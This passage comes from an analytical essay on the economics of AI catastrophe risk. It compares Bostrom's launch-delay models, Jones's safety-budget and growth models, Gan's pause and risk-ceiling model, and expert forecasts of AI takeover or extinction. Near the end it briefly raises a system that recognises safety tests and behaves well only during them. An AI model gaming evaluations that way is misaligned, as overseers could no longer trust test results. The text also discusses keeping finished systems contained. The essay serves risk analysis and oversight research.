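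The death rate changes the recommendation most when the initial risk is moderate. Suppose again that safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Immediate launch is then best at any risk below 19 percent if the death rate is 2.5 percent, but only below about 6 percent at today's death rate.

Estimates for longer delays need to use a death rate that rises as today's population ages. If the rate starts at 0.8 percent and rises steadily, so that people still live another 40 years on average, the best delay for an initial risk of 50 percent is about 13 years instead of 9.4. For an initial risk of 10 percent, the best delay is about two and a half years, whereas in Bostrom's version it is best to launch immediately. The broad pattern stays the same, but the case for launching immediately is weaker.

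The cost of delay also differs greatly between people. In the 50 percent example, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. He concludes that old, sick and poor people would generally benefit from an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

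If years after 70 matter less because a person has already had a full life, AI's potential benefit shrinks and young people have the most to lose from an early launch, so the best launch date moves later. Bostrom rejects this view because the decades after 70 now often bring illness and loneliness, which successful AI is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it can't show how much someone aged 300 would value another century.

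### When cures arrive, and what would come anyway

In the main models, death rates fall as soon as AI launches. Bostrom doubts that the AI systems just before superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would probably face some of the same obstacles.

If cures came 20 years after launch, roughly 40 percent of people would die before then at Bostrom's death rate, and average remaining life after success would fall from 1,400 years to about 870. But the cutoff would fall only from 97 to 95 percent. The best launch date in the 50 percent example would move by only about two months, because the lag would be the same whenever the launch happened. In Jones's model, where the medical gain is smaller, the same lag lowers the cutoff from 26 to 19 percent when gamma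 is 2 and a halved death rate is the only benefit.

Only the part of the benefit that depends on the dangerous technology should count in its favour. If ordinary medicine and safer, weaker AI would provide 10 of the 20 extra years anyway, the cutoff falls from 33 to 17 percent. Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. In Bostrom's example, we can foresee that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because people would be less likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years.

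Critics have complained that he treats this possibility as a side case and ignores the option of preserving people's brains for later revival. He has replied that progress in either would lengthen the best delay, but that longevity research has been slow so far and almost nobody signs up for preservation. The model takes the likelihood of such alternatives in the next few decades as an input and doesn't estimate it.

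Economic growth needs the same correction. In the model where Jones's planner switches an AI on and later off, consumption stops growing once the AI is off. Suppose instead that it would grow at 2 percent a year without AI, with a discount rate of 2 percent. Let V(c) be the discounted welfare of a future that starts from consumption c, without any further use of AI. The planner should then run the AI until

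V(c)/(c·V′(c)) = (g − g0)/δ.

The right side is 8 when AI growth g is 10 percent, ordinary growth g0 is 2 percent and the annual extinction risk δ is 1 percent. With gamma at 1, the left side is 7 + ln c, where c is 1 today. It reaches 8 after 10 years of AI growth, so the planner runs the AI for 10 years instead of 40, and the total extinction risk falls from 33 percent to just under 10 percent. With gamma at 2, the left side is 14c − 1. This is 13 today, already above 8, so the planner never switches the AI on.

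### Growth forecasts and bottlenecks

Even very capable AI might take decades to produce the 10 percent growth that Jones assumed in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an article that appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer, argues that "weak links" hold back the economy, much as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. Desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. (The author note to the Chinese translation adds a detail to Jones's disclosure of his paid position at Anthropic: the company approached him only after the article had reached proofs.)

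In the simplest version of his model, output depends on tasks that machines can do and tasks they cannot, and each is a poor substitute for the other. If the automated tasks make up a share s of the economy and become free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2 percent.

For larger shares, the result depends heavily on how easily one task can replace another. If half of all inputs became unlimited, output would double with a substitution elasticity of 0.5, as in Jones's simple example, but would rise by only 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the journal's managing editor's summary of the article, gives the same 19 percent figure for replacing all cognitive labour.

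Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a fuller model using data on past US automation. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers on individual tasks, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines. They warn that the numbers in their draft may change. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the model suggests that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until some time after 2100. A summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, gives the delay from weak links as 75 years.

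Not everyone accepts such strong bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest of the Jones and Tonetti scenarios, but predicts that earlier automation will raise it to at least 30 percent by then. Jones himself considers a wide range of outcomes plausible, from AI sustaining 2 percent growth, as earlier technologies have, to growth above 10 percent.

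This table applies Jones's earlier welfare equation to such forecasts to show how much they affect the risk cutoff. AI changes only the growth rate, and the faster growth starts immediately and continues forever.

| Growth with AI | Cutoff, gamma = 1 | Cutoff, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10% a year | 36% | 4.9% |
| 13% a year | 44% | 5.3% |
| 30% a year | 67% | 6.3% |

With gamma at 2, assuming 30 percent growth instead of 5 percent changes the highest acceptable risk by about three percentage points. The starting date has a larger effect. Infinite consumption starting today would justify a 7.1 percent risk, but if it started 75 years from now and people had to take the risk today, it would justify only 0.4 percent. If AI's only benefit were a permanent 4 percent rise in consumption, the highest acceptable risk would be about 0.3 percent.

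A small increase in growth can matter more if growth would otherwise be low. Jones notes that growth might have slowed in the past without a series of new inventions such as electricity and computers. If growth would now fall to 1 percent a year without AI, and AI only kept it at 2 percent, the cutoff at gamma 2 would be 2.6 percent, more than half the cutoff for accelerating from 2 to 10 percent.

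Bottlenecks may also cause AI's dangers to arrive before its benefits. Jones points out that weak links slow the gains, because nearly all of them must be removed before growth accelerates. But they may bring the risks forward, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For instance, someone could use an AI that is excellent at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has transformed the economy.

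Health could still matter most in the calculation if medicine has fewer bottlenecks than the rest of the economy. Conversable Economist suggests that people might value several more decades of healthy life more than economic growth. In Jones's model, even halving the death rate 75 years from now justifies taking a risk of about 7 percent today, roughly the same risk that infinite wealth now would justify. But most of the people who would benefit after 75 years haven't been born yet, so this figure is of little relevance to someone who counts only people alive today.

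### Objections to the surgery analogy

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes him for not mentioning that surgeons normally need the patient's consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the launch first, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

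Häggström also objects that the model counts well-being instead of what people want. He expects most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite. The health studies behind his curvature values concern people's own lifespans, not the survival of everyone they know.

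Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This covers only concern for people who are already alive. A wish for humanity to continue, or for one's family to have descendants, favors a later launch, and no similar wish favors an earlier one.

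Häggström also worries about the narrow focus because policymakers might take the results literally, while Bostrom could disown them as mere consequences of a person-affecting view, which counts effects on people who exist anyway. Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has told other critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible combination of views. He also argues that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Working out what one moral view implies is reasonable, but people can easily repeat the 97 percent cutoff without mentioning that it depends on that view.

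Even a modest concern for humanity's survival makes the best launch date much later. In the example with an initial risk of 50 percent, launching after 9.4 years maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today. If they were willing to give up 10 percent of that life expectancy, they could wait 19.6 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 to 6 percent.

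## The probability of an AI catastrophe

Calculating a safety budget, unlike a risk cutoff, requires an estimate of the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He sees little reason to think that 4 percent was ideal, but it suggests that spending on a similar scale to avoid a 1 percent risk from AI would not be outlandish.

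### From a probability to a safety budget

Jones considers a typical person who has income y for a period of about ten years, spends x of it on AI safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors go on to lives worth V, which the person discounts by a factor β. At the best x, the last dollar's cost in consumption equals its gain in safety:

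u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)·c).

Here, s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and the last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

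Jones gives a rough example using figures he regards as lower bounds. He sets η at 0.01 and the risk at 1 percent. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times average US consumption of $56,000 a year. The ratio is therefore 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

Jones's full model gives much larger budgets, mainly because he assumes that safety spending is more effective. At the best budget for a 1 percent risk, η is about 0.28 instead of 0.01. He also assumes that no amount of money can remove more than half the risk. The table shows the best yearly budget at different levels of risk. The rows up to 2 percent are Jones's results, and the last two come from solving his equation for higher risks.

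| Risk with no safety spending | Best budget, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 33% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 39% | 5.3% |

Under the same equation, the break-even risk is about 0.24 percent. Below that, even the first dollar of safety spending reduces risk too little to be worthwhile. Above it, the budget rises steeply and then levels off, because each further dollar removes less risk and comes out of a smaller amount of consumption. Doubling the risk from 0.5 to 1 percent nearly doubles the budget, whereas doubling it from 5 to 10 percent adds only about a fifth. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 percent, the budget could be anywhere from zero to almost a quarter of GDP.

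### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

AI researchers had already given higher figures than the 1 percent Jones chose as a benchmark. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One question was about future AI advances in general, another was about people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is now mostly of historical interest.

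The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance, under two scenarios, that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

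*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance that AI kills every human within ten years at more than one in ten. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and written that neither company was acting responsibly. The article also cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53 percent of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The survey is evidence of widespread worry, but cost-benefit formulas need numerical probabilities rather than answers like "somewhat likely."

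Economists have added little to these estimates. Duncan Weldon's *AI Risks* (2026), a column for the University of Chicago's Clark Center Forum, mentions the warnings and then discusses overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in AI.

The highest figure in use, 75 percent, comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the proposal behind Gan's risk ceilings. It applies to a "takeoff" of 18 months, the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and offers its numbers "for the sake of example". Gan still used the 75 percent as the starting point for the model of risk ceilings, but made clear that it was an assumption.

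*Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) summarizes an expert study that produced some of the most alarming short-term numbers. Its 272 participants judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years.

| Forecast | Outcome | Period and conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, median researcher | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No time limit, or 100 years | 5% or 10% |
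| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Slow progress; by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | The same | Rapid progress; by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Senior safety researcher, cited by SmarterArticles | Death of everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Slattery, expert panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale | Five years, business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |
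| AI Futures Project, illustration | Irreversible AI takeover | Full-speed takeoff | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, illustration | The same | Takeoff with regulators limiting each company's risk | About 40% |

### Why the forecasts are hard to compare

A forecast can depend heavily on how it defines catastrophe. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The panel's figure for an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 1 or 5 percent. The outcomes in Slattery's summary include a financial loss of $100 billion, which a few bad cyberattacks might cause, so those forecasts can't be treated as estimates of extinction risk.

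None of these thresholds exactly matches the worked example, which counts only extinction and a permanent loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold would include a disaster that killed 15 percent of people, even if society later recovered, but exclude a permanent takeover that killed no one.

Time windows can also make different forecasts look alike. The safety researcher's 10 percent covers ten years, and the panel's 10 percent for rapid progress covers the rest of the century. If the hazard is constant between the panel's forecast dates, its experts expect a risk of roughly 2 percent over the next ten years with rapid progress and 0.3 percent with slow progress. (This is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.)

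Jones's model also uses a ten-year period. If each catastrophe killed everyone, the best budget would be about 24 percent of GDP with rapid progress and 4 percent with slow progress. But if each catastrophe killed exactly 10 percent of people, a person's risk of death under rapid progress would be about 0.2 percent, just below the break-even risk, so the best budget would be zero. It is unclear from the panel's question which of these is closer to what the experts had in mind.

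Forecasters also differ in how much safety work they assume will happen. Jones's calculation starts from the risk if nobody spends anything on safety. Most people who forecast a catastrophe presumably expect companies and governments to try to reduce the risk. Some of the institute's panelists wrote that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Such a forecast already includes the benefit of safety work, so using it as Jones's starting point counts that benefit before deciding whether to pay for the work.

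Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 1 percent without spending to reduce it. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. A forecaster who correctly expects this spending and its effect reports 0.67 percent. An analyst who mistakes that forecast for the risk without spending would calculate a best budget of only about 11 percent of GDP.

The forecaster's number would be the right one for choosing between building AI and never building it, because x should reflect the precautions people will actually take. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent needs a different adjustment, because it applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. Someone who gives such a takeoff a 40 percent chance would put the risk from it at 30 percent, then add the risk from slower paths.

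### Combining forecasts into one number

Even forecasters who answer the same question disagree, so an analyst has to combine their answers. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The mean is 13.2 percent and the median is 5 percent.

Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50 percent gives odds of 1 and 10 percent gives odds of 1/9. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.036, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5 percent.

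| Method | Combined risk | Best safety budget in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 42% of GDP |
| Median | 5% | 33% of GDP |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 29% of GDP |

The budget changes only moderately because it has begun to level off at these risks. The choice of method matters more when the only decision is whether to go ahead. In Jones's earlier model, infinite wealth justified a risk of up to 7.1 percent when gamma was 2. Going ahead would be justified under that limit if the risk were estimated by the median or the geometric mean, but not by the mean.

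The mean is the right choice if one of the five forecasters is right about the danger and each is equally likely to be that person. The overall chance of catastrophe is then the average of their probabilities. Expected value in the worked example changes in proportion to x, so it can be calculated from this average alone.

The geometric mean makes more sense if the aim is to pool judgements that reflect different pieces of evidence. With it, new evidence that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the combined odds, so the result is the same whether the update comes before or after the analyst combines the forecasts. The ordinary mean generally lacks this property.

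The geometric mean is very sensitive to very low forecasts. If the most optimistic forecaster said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the combined risk would fall from 3.5 to 0.9 percent, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero. The mean would hardly move, but a confident pessimist can shift it a lot. Raising the top forecast from 50 to 90 percent would lift it to 21 percent. None of these changes would affect the median, so it is more stable, but it can leave out a minority's well-founded fears.

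The mean forecast is the easiest summary to defend in an expected-value calculation, if the analyst would give each forecaster equal credence. Published surveys often lead with the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was above 10 percent for every version of the question. A single summary number does not show how unsure each forecaster is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts on all topics, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

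### How much depends on the probability

The probability of catastrophe is arguably the most important factual input, because credible people disagree about it so much. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. By comparison, raising the forecast of economic growth with AI from 5 to 30 percent a year only doubled Jones's risk cutoff when gamma was 2.

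Jones's formula for the safety budget multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the value of life, so halving either one lowers the best budget from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of GDP. But forecasts of the probability differ by far more than the values of life he considers, which span a threefold range from $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of safety spending might be just as uncertain as the probability, and forecasters have given it much less attention.

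The probability matters less when moral assumptions push the risk cutoff to an extreme. With no weight on future people, the cutoff in the worked example was 50 percent, and only one forecast in the table exceeds it, the 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff. When future people counted for 100 units per living person, the cutoff fell to just under 1 percent, below nearly all the forecasts. Bostrom's cutoff of 97 percent is higher than all of them. A better forecast would change the recommendation only if it moved the probability across the cutoff, so a reader already committed to one of these moral views may learn little from it.

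Some results hardly depend on the probability of catastrophe. Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, partly because the forecasting group Samotsvety had put the chance of a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. The minimum safety productivity needed to keep both of the regulator's promises did not change, because Gan lowers the risk ceiling in proportion to the full-speed risk. Researchers therefore still have to reduce the risk by the same factor.

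### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

As Leigh noted, nobody can estimate the odds of an unprecedented event the way an actuary would, and the forecasters' credentials only partly make up for that. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, which is weak evidence that they can judge risks over the rest of the century. AI experts know the technology better, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how governments will react to it.

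Forecasters may also have something to gain. Weldon notes in the Clark Center Forum column that cynics can see why AI companies would want to emphasize the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. This is a reason to be wary of company statements, but it applies less easily to someone like Coxon, who gave up his job.

People can also come to trust an estimate more as it is repeated. Gan's abstract uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent as its benchmark and contrasts it with the 8 percent risk that remains under one of the proposed policies. Someone who sees only those two percentages could easily mistake them for findings.

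Defenders of these probabilities can reply that a decision implies a probability even if nobody writes one down. Under Jones's other assumptions, a government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk over the next decade were below 0.24 percent. If officials believe the risk is higher, they need another reason not to spend. Stating a number at least lets other people challenge it. For many purposes, people only need to know whether the risk is above or below the break-even value.

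That works only if the plausible estimates fall on the same side of Jones's break-even risk. The sceptics' 0.12 percent is below it even though it covers the rest of the century, while the concerned group's 20 percent is well above it, at about 3 percent per decade if the hazard is constant. Waiting for more evidence may not help much. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

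## How much a pause or safety spending lowers the risk

A high risk of AI catastrophe justifies a policy only if the policy lowers that risk. A programme that halves a 5 percent risk is worth more than one that leaves a 50 percent risk unchanged. The benefit therefore depends on safety productivity, which is how much catastrophe risk a given amount of safety research removes.

### What money buys

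In the paper on safety budgets, Jones divides the risk into a part that money can remove and a part that it can't. The removable share is φ (phi). The fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one whole year's GDP on safety is ξ (xi). Let δ0 be the risk without any spending, T the number of years until the danger arrives, and s the share of GDP that goes to safety in each of those years. The remaining risk is

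δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0(1 − ξ)^(Ts).

The exponent Ts is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, φ and ξ are both 0.5 and T is 10, so spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending one year's GDP, about $29 trillion for the United States, would remove a quarter of the whole risk. Spending a second year's GDP would remove only another eighth.

The table shows Jones's best budgets for a risk of 1 percent.

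| Removable share (φ) | Effect of one year's GDP (ξ) | Best budget, share of GDP each year | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.8% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.9% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20.8% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.2% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 43% |

More effective spending can call for a smaller budget. When ξ is 0.8, society removes most of the removable risk with less money and has little reason to spend more.

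The first dollar removes the most risk, so the best budget is zero if even that dollar is not worthwhile. At s = 0, risk falls at the rate −T·ln(1 − ξ)·φδ0 as s rises. Avoiding certain death is worth W years of consumption. In Jones's main case W is about 122, because people will have used up ten years of their lives by the time the danger arrives, and they discount the rest a little. Spending nothing is best when

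−T·ln(1 − ξ) · φδ0 · W < 1.

The left side is 4.2 in the main case. It drops below 1 if less than 12 percent of the risk is removable, or if a year's GDP would eliminate less than 15 percent of the removable part.

However, these budgets fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, or about $88,000 per person at Jones's consumption figure of $56,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

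Counting the spending in all ten years removes T from the condition above, so the left side becomes 0.42 and the best budget at a 1 percent risk is zero. The break-even risk rises from 0.24 percent to about 2.4 percent. Each budget the equation gives is then the best budget for a risk ten times as high, so the table above applies to a 10 percent risk, and the best budget at a 5 percent risk falls from 33 percent of GDP to 8.3 percent.

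Even the corrected budgets depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Jones assumes a value for ξ and varies it from 0 to 0.99 in his simulations. In the formula, the first dollars are also only slightly more effective than later ones, although safety research might have cheap opportunities that are still unfunded. If spending 1 percent of one year's GDP could cut a 1 percent risk by a tenth, it would cost about $850 per person and provide a benefit worth $10,000 per person. A modest programme could therefore be well worth funding even if a huge one is not.

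### Running an AI and improving it

Time may also buy safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan follows a developer through a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The hazard of catastrophe in any month is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger per month of running a model at its current capability level, and k is the danger of each step to a higher level. Speed is the number of steps per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 (ln 2) in S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained from studying today's model still lowers the hazard from later, stronger models.

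In this model, a developer that moves half as fast spends twice as long at each level, which doubles the danger from operating AI models. The danger from the steps stays the same, because the developer still takes all of them. A slowdown therefore raises the total risk unless the extra months produce enough knowledge. One of Gan's rules cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and delays the end of the takeoff by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

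Over a full-speed takeoff, the monthly hazard rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20. Three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

### The value of a month's pause

A pause stops the steps, but people continue to operate the current model. Gan writes the value of a short pause, per month, as

v = mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly danger of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. That lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

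The value of a one-month pause falls as development proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to operate, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. If the developer moves the idle research computers to safety work, a one-month pause at the start removes 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

A 12-month pause at the start multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, so the total hazard is 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent, down from 75 percent. This reduction is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project judged that a regime of outside risk assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan represented that regime as a 12-month pause during which computing power does not grow, then set the productivity of safety research to the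 value that produces 40 percent.

The same equation shows what the pause would achieve with other values.

| Safety productivity, relative to Gan's value | Later hazard removed by a month's research | Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 57% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 17% |

In the worked example with A1 at 2 and no weight on future people, the risk cutoff was 50 percent. A year's pause brings the risk below that cutoff only if safety productivity is at least 70 percent of Gan's value, which means removing about 5.8 percent of later hazard per month. Below that break-even value, never building the technology is better than building it after the pause. (This leaves out the people who die of other causes during the year.)

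How many percentage points the pause takes off the risk depends on the full-speed risk. If that risk were 10 percent instead of 75, the same pause with the same productivity would lower it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 6 percentage points instead of 35.

### Evidence on safety productivity

Gan says nobody has measured the effect of safety research on the hazard. Dario Amodei argues that today's models make the research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but he does not estimate how fast it lowers the risk. Published assumptions differ widely. In Gan's scenario, a year of research at the developer's usual level removes 64 percent of later hazard, while in the middle case of Bostrom's constant-progress model, the risk falls by 10 percent per year.

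It would be difficult to measure how much a pause or safety spending lowers the risk. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after they apply a new safety technique, but converting a lower failure rate into a lower probability of catastrophe requires knowing how the two are related. They also cannot wait for real catastrophes and compare the results. A guest on Tom Reed's podcast says that in other AI research, a developer whose experiment produces a weak model notices and tries again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

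Researchers would also have to find out whether their knowledge carries over to stronger models. If the developer moves its idle research computers to safety work and all the resulting knowledge carries over, a 12-month pause at the start lowers Gan's risk estimate from 75 percent to 15 percent. If half the knowledge is obsolete by the end of the takeoff, the same pause lowers it only to about 31 percent.

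By Gan's estimate, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 100 percent makes safety learning only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because developers learn by watching their released models, and that the other half has diminishing returns to computing power.

### Pausing early or late

Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about when to pause. In his phased model, researchers make moderate progress on safety until the dangerous system exists, because they can only study its weaker predecessors. Progress speeds up once developers have built the system but not yet launched it, because researchers can then probe it directly and use it to help with their work. Progress slows after they make the easiest discoveries.

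| Phase | Length | Risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after it exists | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% |

Suppose the system already exists and the five-year phase removes 5 percent a year. With an initial risk of 5 percent, the best pause lasts 3.6 months and lowers the risk to 3.5 percent. With an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves the risk. At 80 percent, it lasts 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends when a phase ends, because the safety gained from another month drops suddenly at that point. If the five-year phase removed 10 percent a year instead, the best pause for an initial risk of 50 percent would last 4.1 years.

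Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up the system's development. In one example, the system is five years away, the initial risk is 20 percent, and research removes 5 percent of the risk per year until the system arrives. The best plan is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10.5 percent. Keeping the default schedule and then pausing for the best length of time would lower the risk only to about 9.4 percent, and people would wait four and a half years longer. Bostrom summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date that much.

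Bostrom and Gan disagree partly about how much faster safety research becomes. In Bostrom's model, the rate of progress jumps 11- to 23-fold when the system appears. Gan tests a case in which the yield of safety research triples over the takeoff, and this alone does not make a later pause better. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2, but the remaining risk is only slightly lower, at 27 percent instead of 30.

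A bigger difference is when catastrophe can happen. In Bostrom's model it can happen only at launch, so a system is harmless until then and all the risk still lies ahead when the pause begins. In Gan's scenario, risk accumulates throughout development and stops when the takeoff ends. Just before that point, merely operating the strongest model with the safety knowledge gained during full-speed development carries a hazard of 0.6 a month, or roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe during a one-month pause.

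To model a world that becomes more dangerous during a late pause, Bostrom doubles the ordinary death rate from 2.5 to 5 percent a year. The best pause then shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and from 6.3 to 2.6 years if it is 80 percent. But the danger he adds is nearly 300 times smaller than Gan's rate of 0.6 a month.

A late pause therefore makes sense if developers can keep a finished system contained while they study it. Switching it off would be safer but would prevent much of the research that makes the pause valuable. Gan also finds that a late pause can be worthwhile if danger continues after the takeoff, because the new knowledge then protects people for longer.

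### Letting tests decide the launch date

A developer can begin a pause without setting its length in advance. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time.

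By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then gives a risk of 24 percent after a pass and 64 percent after a failure. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, so the launch date can't be fixed in advance.

These tests can separate a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Their usefulness also depends on more dangerous systems failing more often. This would not hold for a system that recognized the tests and behaved well during them, and repeated passes would then be falsely reassuring. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when results are bad.

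### When a rival does not stop

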